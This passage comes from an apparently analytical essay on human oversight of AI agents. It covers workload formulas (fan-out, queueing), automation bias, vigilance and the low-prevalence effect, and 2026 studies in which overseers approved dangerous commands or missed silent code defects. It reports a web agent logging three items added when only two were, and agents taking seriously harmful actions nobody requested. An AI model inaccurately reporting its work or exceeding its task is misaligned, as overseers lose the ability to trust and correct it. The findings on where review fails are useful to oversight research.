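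The task in a second experiment is more like approving a plan. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve their decisions.

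A later version of the study, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), reports that only bare recommendations improved on unaided decisions, whereas in the 2025 version both kinds of AI help did. Evaluators who also read the reasons rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced, apparently because they stopped checking for themselves. In both versions, adding explanations increased compliance without improving the quality of decisions.

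This result does not transfer directly to agents. The evaluators deferred most when the AI recommended a "no", which led them to reject good ideas. An agent's request for permission is in effect a recommendation to say "yes", and nobody in this experiment had to stop a machine from doing damage.

### The naturalistic reply

Naturalistic researchers have two main replies. The first is that the formulas did better than people at tasks where nobody could have been an expert. Most of the work that Grove and colleagues reviewed involved predictions in noisy or very complex situations, such as forecasts of suicide attempts or of how long a psychiatric patient will stay in hospital. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. Kahneman accepts this reply, and writes with Klein that the results show only that people do worse than formulas where the available cues are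 weak, not that people are inept.

They add that no study in Meehl's tradition has found clinicians overlooking a strong cue that the formula used. Much of the formulas' advantage came from applying weak cues consistently. People usually find simple, reliable cues if they get enough practice and quick, accurate feedback.

The reply fits some cases better than others. Formulas also had a large advantage at detecting throat infections, which a laboratory test can confirm. Still, the reply limits what Meehl's evidence can show about overseers. They may resemble psychologists forecasting violence or nurses spotting a sick baby, depending on whether faults in an agent's work leave reliable signs and whether overseers get the chance to learn them.

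The second reply is that experiments remove the cues that experts use. Xu and colleagues concede that their physicians had to judge from a photograph alone, without the patient's age or history or a physical examination. This may partly explain why they did so badly without the AI. When experts show no expertise in a test without their usual cues, the result is weak evidence about their normal work.

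Biases also occur outside the laboratory, and Kahneman and Klein call the opposite view a caricature. Researchers have found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property deals, and Kahneman was himself overconfident when assessing officer candidates as part of an ordinary job.

The objection is also weaker for overseers of agents than for doctors or firefighters. A laboratory can't reproduce a spongy roof, but it can show a developer the same request, script and log as on a working day. It can't easily reproduce the developer's knowledge of this particular shop, or the months of harmless approvals that came before. Without that knowledge, overseers may look worse in an experiment than they are, and without those months of approvals they may look better. An experimenter could deal with much of this by planting faults in the developer's real work, but would have to make sure that nobody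 ran the faulty scripts.

### Two yardsticks for the same person

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about most things but found that they rarely did. They describe their sharpest differences as emotional. Kahneman enjoys seeing overconfident pseudo-experts humbled, and Klein enjoys stories about bureaucratic decision-making going wrong. Both recommend the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why.

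The two schools still disagree partly because they measure people against different standards. Naturalistic researchers usually call people experts if their colleagues agree that they are among the best and some evidence of success supports that opinion. A fire captain, for example, is an expert if others say that the fire would have spread less under that captain's command. Heuristics-and-biases researchers prefer to compare a person with the best possible use of the same information, which a good formula provides.

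In an invented test, developers review 100 scripts, 50 of them faulty. The average developer catches 20 of the faults and the most respected one catches 35. A formula that combines three facts about each script catches 45, and all of them raise the same number of false alarms. A naturalistic researcher would rightly call the respected developer an expert and want to know how she does it, while a heuristics-and-biases researcher would rightly point out that she missed ten faults she had the information to catch.

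Anyone deciding whether to let an agent work on a live database needs a third standard, the number of faults the organisation can tolerate. The respected developer let 15 through. That could be fine if they were typing errors on a web page and disastrous if they were errors in customers' orders. Her reputation and her distance from the formula do not show whether 15 is tolerable, so a prediction of failure has to include how often faults will get through as well as where. Experiments can supply that rate directly, unlike a table of cognitive demands.

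### Replacing the judge

If formulas make better judgements than people, the obvious remedy is to replace people with formulas. Kahneman and Klein agree that this has worked for personal loans. Only a small share of borrowers default, and it is hard to predict which ones will. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers with algorithms that use objective data about applicants rather than subjective impressions of their reliability. Loan decisions have become faster, cheaper and less prone to bias by race or gender.

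Algorithms have a clear advantage in two settings. In one, the cues are so weak that people can't find them or use them consistently. In the other, events are so predictable that people fail only when their attention lapses. Kahneman and Klein mention the automatic trains at airports as an example of the second. Approving an agent's routine requests looks like this second setting, since almost all of them are harmless. This favours automated checks such as the one in Claude Code, at least for requests whose danger a program can recognise.

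But Klein's side stresses that a trustworthy algorithm is hard to build. Its designers need to know which variables matter, measure success reliably, and collect enough similar cases. The benefits must justify the expense, and conditions must not change so much that the algorithm becomes obsolete. Lenders find out which borrowers defaulted, but a company that uses agents may never find out which approvals were mistakes. Its agents also change whenever the developer releases a new model, so a check that used to catch mistakes may start to miss them.

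For reasons like these, Kahneman and Klein agree that when an algorithm replaces human judgement, people still need to monitor how well it performs and whether conditions have changed. They also agree that this supervision is hard to maintain, because people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions. They cite experiments on automation bias by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick.

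If the web shop uses an automated check to approve requests, the developer no longer has to read sixty harmless ones in a row. The developer must instead notice the rare bad request that the check approves, while seeing even fewer requests than before.

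## The case for calculating workload: time budgets, queues and simulated operators

An automated check leaves the developer with fewer requests to read, but the developer still needs enough time to read them. Engineers who model workload think they can calculate from a job's design whether there will be enough time, before anyone is hired to do it. If 40 requests arrive in an hour and a proper review of each takes two minutes, the overseer needs 80 minutes to review them all, so even a skilled overseer could not keep up.

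This approach lets an engineer use a few numbers to compare designs that nobody has built yet, such as one developer overseeing six agents and one overseeing ten. It also avoids some difficulties of the other two approaches, because the engineer doesn't have to rely on what overseers remember about their decisions, or put people in front of a working system and plant faults in it.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

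The basic formula comes from research on robots in the early 2000s. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich wanted to measure how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. For an AI agent that asks for approval, neglect time runs from one decision to the next request, and interaction time covers reading the request, deciding and answering.

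Suppose the web shop's coding agents each run for 10 minutes on average and then need a decision that takes the developer 2 minutes. Each agent uses 2 minutes of the developer's time in every 12, or one sixth, so the developer can look after six of them. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can attend to before some must wait:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

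Here the developer can handle 10/2 + 1 = 6 agents. While one agent works alone for 10 minutes, the developer can make five two-minute decisions for other agents, and the "+ 1" counts the first agent.

The result depends heavily on how long a review takes. If careful review takes 3 minutes, fan-out falls to 10/3 + 1 = 4.3, and a manager who has already assigned six agents has too many to oversee.

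Making agents more independent does not necessarily let one person oversee more of them. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can raise its neglect time, and that a robot may run for longer only because its operator spent longer instructing it. With AI agents, a longer run usually leaves more to check. If an agent works alone for an hour and its work takes 12 minutes to review, fan-out is 60/12 + 1 = 6, the same as before.

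In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets. The researchers offered cash prizes because some paid volunteers in earlier trials had made little effort. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and the researchers counted how many were moving at once.

| Type of robot | Average number moving, many obstacles | Average number moving, fewer obstacles |
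|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The formula implies this pattern, since cleverer robots in an easier maze run for longer on their own. Olsen and Wood also worked backwards from the results to estimate interaction time. All three robot types had the same controls, so their estimates should have matched, and in these races they did, within the margin of error. On a smaller screen, where people had to scroll, the estimates rose by 25% to 46% and differed between types, so interaction time can depend on the display as well as the operator.

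This supports the formula as a rough guide to how many robots people can keep busy. It is weaker evidence that the formula works for oversight. The simulated robots never crashed or did any harm, so nobody had to notice that one was about to do something dangerous.

### What happens when agents have to wait

Six agents would fit the developer's time exactly only if they took perfect turns. In practice, two agents will sometimes stop within seconds of each other, and at other times none will need anything. Engineers have long used a standard model from queueing theory for the same problem with mechanics who look after a fixed number of machines. There can never be more than six requests at once, because an agent that is already waiting can't make another.

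The model also assumes that running times and review times follow an exponential distribution. This makes short times common and long ones rare, and it means an agent that has run for nine minutes is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just started. Real review times probably vary less, which would shorten the waits somewhat.

With N agents, neglect time NT and interaction time IT, the share of time in which the developer has nothing to do is

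P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] × (IT/NT)ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to N

The developer is busy for the rest of the time, 1 − P₀. Each agent then gets a decision every N × IT / (1 − P₀) minutes on average. Subtracting the time it spends running and under review leaves the time it spends waiting:

wait = N × IT / (1 − P₀) − NT − IT

For four agents, IT/NT is 0.2 and the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.48 + 0.192 + 0.038 = 2.51. P₀ is therefore 1/2.51, or about 0.40, so the developer is busy 60% of the time. The wait is 4 × 2/0.602 − 12 = 1.3 minutes.

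| Agents | Developer busy | Average wait for a decision | Agents running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 8.4 minutes | 4.9 |

With six agents, the developer is idle for about a fifth of the day, but requests still wait almost three minutes on average. Going from six agents to ten adds less than one agent's worth of work and leaves the developer almost no idle time. If reviews take 3 minutes, six agents keep the developer busy 93% of the time, and the average wait rises to 6.4 minutes.

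Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a remote pilot who handles the radio calls of several air taxis. Their model, simpler than the one above, lets the queue grow without limit. They took the length of a call from an earlier experiment with pilots and simulated 1,000 half-hour shifts for each number of aircraft. With 4 aircraft, the pilot was busy 28% of the time and a call waited 6 seconds on average. With 12, the pilot was busy 80% of the time and the average wait was 56 seconds, almost ten times as long. In one simulated shift, the pilot made calls for 11 and a half minutes without a break.

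That is still the best case, because the simulated pilot moved from one call to the next instantly, which Saephan and Sadler admit no human could do.

### Tasks that clash and simulated operators

A queue model assumes that the overseer does one thing at a time, but people can do some things together. Most drivers can listen to the news while driving, for example, but few can safely read it. The psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory explains the difference. Two tasks interfere with each other more when they use the same sense (such as sight or hearing), the same kind of processing (such as words or spatial judgement) or the same kind of response (such as speech or hand movements).

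Modellers turn this into scores. In an invented example, reading the merge script has a difficulty of 3 and reading another agent's request has a difficulty of 2. Both tasks use sight and words, so the modeller adds a penalty of 1 for each of these shared demands, making 7 in total. Listening for an alarm tone has a difficulty of 1 and shares neither demand, so combining it with reading the script scores 4.

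The theory mostly implies that overseers of AI agents will struggle to do two things at once, because nearly everything an agent produces is text on a screen. An alarm could alert the developer that a second agent is waiting, but it would not help them read two scripts at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, likewise assume that people solve complex problems one at a time, however quickly they switch between them.

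Task-network simulation combines the queue and the scores. An analyst draws the job as a network of small tasks joined by arrows. Each task has a range of durations and a score for each mental resource it uses, and each arrow has a probability. In the web shop, the developer might open the script after 70% of requests and approve the rest straight away. A computer simulates the job thousands of times with random durations and adds up the scores whenever tasks overlap.

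*Using Discrete-Event Simulation For Cognitive Workload Modeling And System Evaluation* describes models of this kind, built with a program called IMPRINT. Designers can use them to look for periods when an operator has too much to do, or so little that they get bored. The simulation is more useful than fan-out for predicting breakdowns because it can identify a particular step. For the web shop, it could mark the moment when a second agent asks for approval while the developer is watching the live merge.

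The analyst still has to decide which score counts as overload. Workload is also partly subjective. A presentation from AFIT, the US Air Force's graduate school, quotes a definition of workload as the "perceived" relationship between the mental capacity a person has and the amount a task requires. Two overseers with the same score may feel or perform differently.

### What happened when people supervised several drones

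Cummings and Mitchell report that in several earlier studies, operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the developer in the example could supervise four agents, two fewer than fan-out allowed. Supervising five would take up 72% of the developer's time.

Saephan and Sadler add a lower limit of 40%, below which performance also suffers, and calculate that a pilot would stay between the two limits with 6 to 10 air taxis. They warn that the right range may depend on the job. Their calculation covers only radio calls, so a pilot with other duties would reach 70% with fewer air taxis.

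Cummings and Mitchell's experiment suggests that busy time is only part of the problem. Twelve people, most of them with flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person flew two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Cummings and Mitchell then measured what made drones wait when they needed help.

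- While the operator was working on that drone's problem, it waited 82 seconds on average.
- While the operator was busy with another drone, it waited 35 seconds.
- While the operator was doing nothing else but hadn't noticed the problem, it waited 264 seconds.

The longest delays therefore came from operators forgetting that a drone was circling over its target, or letting one fly into a danger zone without trying to redirect it, rather than from the queue. These delays made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

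Cummings and Mitchell put both kinds of delay into the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With four agents, each waits 1.3 minutes in the queue for the developer, and fan-out is 10/3.3 + 1 = 4.0. If the developer also takes a minute on average to notice that an agent needs help, fan-out falls to about 3.3. In the drone experiment, adding the delays cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four displays the operators used.

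One of these displays resembles the automated approval of agents' actions. The computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Operators had far less to do, but predicted capacity still fell by 36% because they failed to notice things. Another display warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

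Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays could easily be due to chance. The finding that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting is more reliable, because it held in both the quiet and the busy sessions. It matters more when a developer watching agents in real time has to notice without help that one has gone wrong than when an agent alerts the developer by stopping to ask for approval.

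Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from 2 to 12, according to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, which attributes much of the variation to studies that mixed watching vehicles with operating them. In its own experiment, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles without operating them. Stewart Birrell, who directs a transport research centre at Coventry University, concluded that five vehicles are enough to be efficient without overwhelming the operator.

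The figure of five does not carry over to coding agents, because an overseer can see at a glance that a car has stopped in the road but has to read a script to find out what it does. The formula can still be used for a new job if its numbers come from that job.

### Military and cyber agents

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They argue that people can supervise agents well only if they have a manageable number of them and enough time to step in, but they don't say how many agents are manageable. They also note that earlier research on remote supervision found the time available to be one of the best predictors of whether people took over successfully, and often a better one than experience. This supports calculating workload, since a designer can calculate available time without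 interviewing an expert.

Richard and colleagues also describe a scenario in which an AI system keeps reassigning tasks as the status of military units changes. The system's output determines how many items each officer has to watch, regardless of how many officers there are. Officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is fastest, so in the formula, neglect time shrinks when the stakes are highest. The researchers leave the question of how to test supervision to later work because it requires experiments with people.

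*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) discusses a submarine sailor who must monitor the security of a network with nearly a thousand nodes. An AI system investigates unusual events and writes out its reasoning faster than anyone can read it. Security teams on land are already in a similar position. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about one every 19 seconds, and could not act on 67% of them.

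Conklin and colleagues object mainly to the assumption that a reviewer always has the same capacity. On a submarine, the sailor who reviews alerts also helps to track other vessels and plan the use of weapons, and has much less attention to spare in crowded waters than on a quiet voyage. They propose estimating the sailor's load from the submarine's instruments. For example, tracking more than 15 vessels would count as a high load, and the system would then show the sailor fewer low-value alerts. They have not tested this, and call the link between such readings and review quality a hypothesis.

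The point applies to calmer workplaces too. If the web shop's developer needs 2 minutes for a review in the morning but 4 in the afternoon, when customers are calling, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5. A manager who used the daily average would assign too many agents for the afternoon.

### Overseers who work faster

The most serious objection to these calculations is that they take review time as given, while real overseers shorten it under pressure. Suppose the developer with ten agents gets tired of the queue and cuts the review of each script from two minutes to one. The average wait drops from 8.4 minutes to 1.7, and the developer is busy 79% of the time instead of 98%. The overload has almost gone from a manager's dashboard, but the developer will probably miss more faults in the shorter reviews.

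Measuring review times at work could make this worse. An engineer who timed the hurried developer would put one minute into the formula and get a fan-out of 10/1 + 1 = 11. The less carefully people review, the more agents the formula allows them. Habituation can shorten reviews too, even without pressure.

The air-taxi data contain a small sign of hurrying. Pilots' radio calls averaged 14.6 seconds with 4 aircraft and 13.6 seconds with 12, though the pilots may only have spoken faster. Radio calls follow a set form that leaves little to cut, whereas a developer reading a script can skip much of it. Saephan and Sadler reasonably excluded 26 calls in which the pilot failed to repeat the controller's instruction, a routine check against mishearing, because they wanted to measure the length of a normal call. But a study of oversight should count skipped checks like these, and Saephan and Sadler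 do not report whether they were more common when pilots had more aircraft.

Modellers can reply that they can model the effects of pressure too. In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) had 74 people supervise mixed teams of simulated unmanned vehicles. The busier people were, the longer vehicles waited because of lapses in attention. When they added this relationship to their simulation, the simulation reproduced the results more accurately and made better predictions for teams with a different mix of vehicles.

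This is good evidence that including a human weakness can improve a model. But Donmez and colleagues modelled people who respond late, and the objection is about people who respond on time without checking properly. To cover them, a modeller would need measurements, made with seeded errors, of how the share of faults caught depends on review time. If developers caught 80% of faults in a two-minute review and 50% in a one-minute review, halving the time would raise the share they miss from 20% to 50%.

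A modeller could also treat the two minutes as a requirement instead of a forecast. With ten agents, the developer then can't give every request two minutes without a long queue, so either the agents will wait or the reviews will get worse. This seems to me the better reply, because it still holds when people hurry. It predicts that the arrangement will fail, but not which faults the developer will miss.

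No workload calculation can show that an overseer with plenty of time will succeed. A developer with only one agent to oversee and a free afternoon would still approve the faulty merge if they did not know that some couples share an email address.

### Where the numbers come from

An agent's log records when it starts and stops, but that isn't enough to measure neglect time. Olsen and Wood first tried something similar by timing how long robots ran before they got stuck. The figures were much too high because operators often stepped in earlier, when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or did not trust it to get past an obstacle. Olsen and Wood had to switch to measuring how long robots stayed active between instructions in real use, which an engineer can't do before anyone has used the system.

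In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) say their new model is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time. Goodrich, who helped to introduce fan-out, co-wrote the paper.

Interaction time is harder to measure, because most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. An observer can reliably time only the giving of the command, which Olsen and Wood found to be a minor part of the total.

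Engineers often depend on task analysis because, before they can simulate a job, someone has to list its steps, their order and the decisions between them. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a naval example in which the operator identifies a contact and, if it is an enemy, may send an underwater vehicle to attack it. Engineers have also used such lists to make predictions about telephone operators, in Project Ernestine, and about crews in nuclear control rooms.

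For oversight, the list has to include the steps a careful reviewer would take, even if most reviewers skip them. An experienced database administrator might tell an interviewer that reviewers should check, before any merge, for accounts that share an email address but have different names. If that check takes a minute, a proper review takes 3 minutes instead of 2, and fan-out is 4.3 instead of 6. If the interviewer never hears about the check, the engineer will calculate that six agents are manageable, and nothing in the calculation will show that a step is missing.

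## Do overseers fail from overload, habit or missing evidence?

A workload calculation can't predict the failures of overseers who have enough time, and interviews and error experiments miss some failures too, so it matters which kinds actually occur. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on this, and older research on radar operators and radiologists helps to interpret it.

### A dangerous command in plain view

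In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they approved or refused an AI agent's commands in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and nothing harmful ran if they approved the command.

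Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. The check allowed the other 116, and testers refused 6 of those, so 110 got past both. Having these testers review whatever the check let through would have reduced its misses by only about 5%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like habituation. But habituation during the session can explain only a small part of the failures, because 83% of testers approved the command even early on, when they had seen few prompts. Testers may, however, have already formed the habit in earlier work with agents.

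The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. If people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, as seems likely, the long sessions contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

Overload and missing evidence fit these failures less well. The dangerous command was on the screen, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the testers had to watch several agents at once. Missing knowledge is harder to rule out, because some testers may not have understood the commands they saw. A chart in Anthropic's announcement describes the testers as paid developers, but the announcement gives no examples of the commands.

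The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch such a command at work. The testers weren't using their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also published the result when announcing that it was making the automated check the default, so it had a commercial reason to present human review unfavourably. Still, the test is good evidence that people can fail badly at a step where the danger is visible.

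Usage data from real work are harder to interpret because most permission prompts are harmless. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier. But if 1 prompt in 100 is dangerous, an overseer who rejects every dangerous prompt and approves the rest will still approve 99%.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point avoided permission prompts by switching off the checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

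Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This does not show that manual approval caused the difference, because a model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

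### Faults that rarely appear

People do much better when bad requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people with no software background approved or refused each of an assistant's 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the 18 went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants blocked 60% of these and refused about 6% of the actions the task required.

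These novices caught more than four times as large a share of the bad requests as Anthropic's testers. The comparison is loose, because Yan's prompts described each action in plain words and the sessions were short. But the proportion of requests that were bad also differed greatly, from 7 in 18 to one in a whole session, and psychologists have known for decades that this affects detection.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search images of mock baggage for tools among other everyday objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

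Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers in normal work than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of up to 30% for radiologists and 95% for airport baggage screeners.

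People might miss rare targets because they become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or because they want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell the two apart. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person demands before reporting a target. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, then

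miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

share of harmless items wrongly reported = Φ(−c − d′/2)

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 misses 16% of targets and wrongly reports 16% of harmless items. If rare targets raise the criterion to 0.6, the reviewer misses 34% of targets and wrongly reports 5% of harmless items. The miss rate roughly doubles even though the reviewer can distinguish targets from harmless items as well as before.

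*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this pattern. People's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished.

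Telling people after every answer whether they were right made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues think this is because the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. When an agent carries on without trouble after each approval, its overseer may similarly learn that there is usually nothing to find.

A shift in the criterion differs from habituation because a habituated overseer stops reading requests, whereas one with a high criterion for refusing may read a request, feel some doubt and approve it anyway. We could tell the two apart in Anthropic's test if the company had published how often testers refused safe requests.

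Suppose overseers refused 3% of safe requests early in a session, and after 50 prompts caught only 5% of dangerous commands. If they still refused 3% of safe requests at that point, they had almost stopped telling safe requests from dangerous ones. If that rate had fallen to 0.5%, they could tell them apart as well as before and had only become more reluctant to refuse. Without the later refusal rate for safe requests, nobody can tell which happened.

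### Long watches

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments disappear quickly, whereas screening images stay on the screen until someone responds. Permission prompts also stay until someone answers them, so vigilance experiments are a better model for overseers who watch an agent's actions scroll past in real time than for those who answer prompts.

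Vigilance research began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He had volunteers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. Later studies mostly found the same early drop in group averages, though individuals rarely follow such a smooth curve.

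Researchers still disagree about whether this is a kind of overload. Some think constant checking uses up limited mental resources, and in some experiments performance did fall faster when the task was harder. Others think the cause is underload, because monotony lets the mind wander. In some experiments, people did worse on one easy task than on two tasks at once, and a more engaging task improved performance. But *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that early versions of the underload theory could not explain why people find watching tiring and stressful.

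Both theories may be partly right. Hemmerich and colleagues mention one study in which performance fell when mental load was low or high but not when it was moderate, although a later study did not reproduce this. The first result implies that giving an overseer fewer agents can worsen performance. Saephan and Sadler allow for this by setting a lower limit of 40% busy time, but fan-out does not account for it.

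Vigilance may not decline among overseers of agents. Peter Hancock argues that laboratories create the decline by making people watch something they have no reason to care about. In one study of mammography, where the stakes are high, sensitivity did not fall over time. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people who monitor surveillance feeds do get worse during realistic tasks. The web shop's developer would have reason to care about the merge, but probably less about the hundredth file the agent opens.

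### Faults that pass the checks

In Anthropic's test, anyone who read the command could see the danger. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the danger isn't visible. After interviewing 12 regular AI users, they ran an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six short functions, one after another.

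The agent's code was correct for two of the functions, had an obvious fault that made the supplied checks fail for two others, and had a silent defect for the remaining two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when they were satisfied.

They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 usable tasks (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in the other 43.

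| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the given example | 23 |
| Tested for a different risk | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In nearly four fifths of the failures, participants never ran a check that could have exposed the defect. One function was supposed to total a gym member's charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example would not have revealed this, and neither would a reasonable test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero.

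Missing evidence therefore best describes most of these failures, but the evidence was missing only because participants had not produced it. The seven self-rated advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 39% for the 23 intermediates and 17% for the six beginners. So some participants probably did not know which case was worth testing. Missing knowledge is hard to separate from missing evidence when overseers have to create the evidence themselves.

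Overload is a poor explanation, since each participant had one agent and one task and could decide when to stop. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. This difference does not show that more time prevents failures, because some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the defect after finding it. Participants filled in a standard workload questionnaire after each task, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report the scores, so we cannot tell whether people who missed defects felt more overloaded.

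The confidence results are close to what heuristics-and-biases researchers would predict. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed tasks with ratings. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. A manager could make some use of these thoroughness ratings, but only by comparing each person's rating with their usual one, because some people always rate themselves highly.

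One result suggests that people relax very quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This would fit habituation, or a criterion that rises again after a single success. But the 9% comes from six people, and overall, participants caught silent defects about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

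Participants also detected more silent defects as the session went on, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. They had seen their results in between. In the second half, more of their checks were relevant to the task and they were better at recognising what the checks showed, though they did not make extra checks more often. Habituation would have made detection worse over time. However, four of the six tasks contained a fault of some kind, so the experiment can't show what happens after a long run of tasks without faults.

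### People supervising a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues observed twelve employees of a large technology company supervising a live agent. The employees used Magentic-UI, a research system in which an agent browses the web while its user watches, approves important actions and can take over. Each employee ran three tasks at once.

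One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two items.

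Overload could explain some of these failures, since three tasks were running. But people also missed errors when they judged finished runs one at a time. In a second study with 12 people, participants judged 39% of the wrong answers correctly when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. However, the two displays were used with different tasks.

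People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. They judged whether the steps made sense instead of whether the agent had carried them out correctly, which resembles attribute substitution.

For a third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 new people. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance. People's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

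Unlike the programmers, people in this study spent about as long on the errors they missed as on those they caught. With the old display, they spent an average of 252 seconds when they accepted a wrong answer and 271 when they rejected one. With the new display, they spent 234 and 230 seconds. They did not have to repair anything, so the similar times support the suspicion that much of the programmers' extra time went on repairs. However, the loose five-minute limit may also have evened out the times.

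### Where overload shows up

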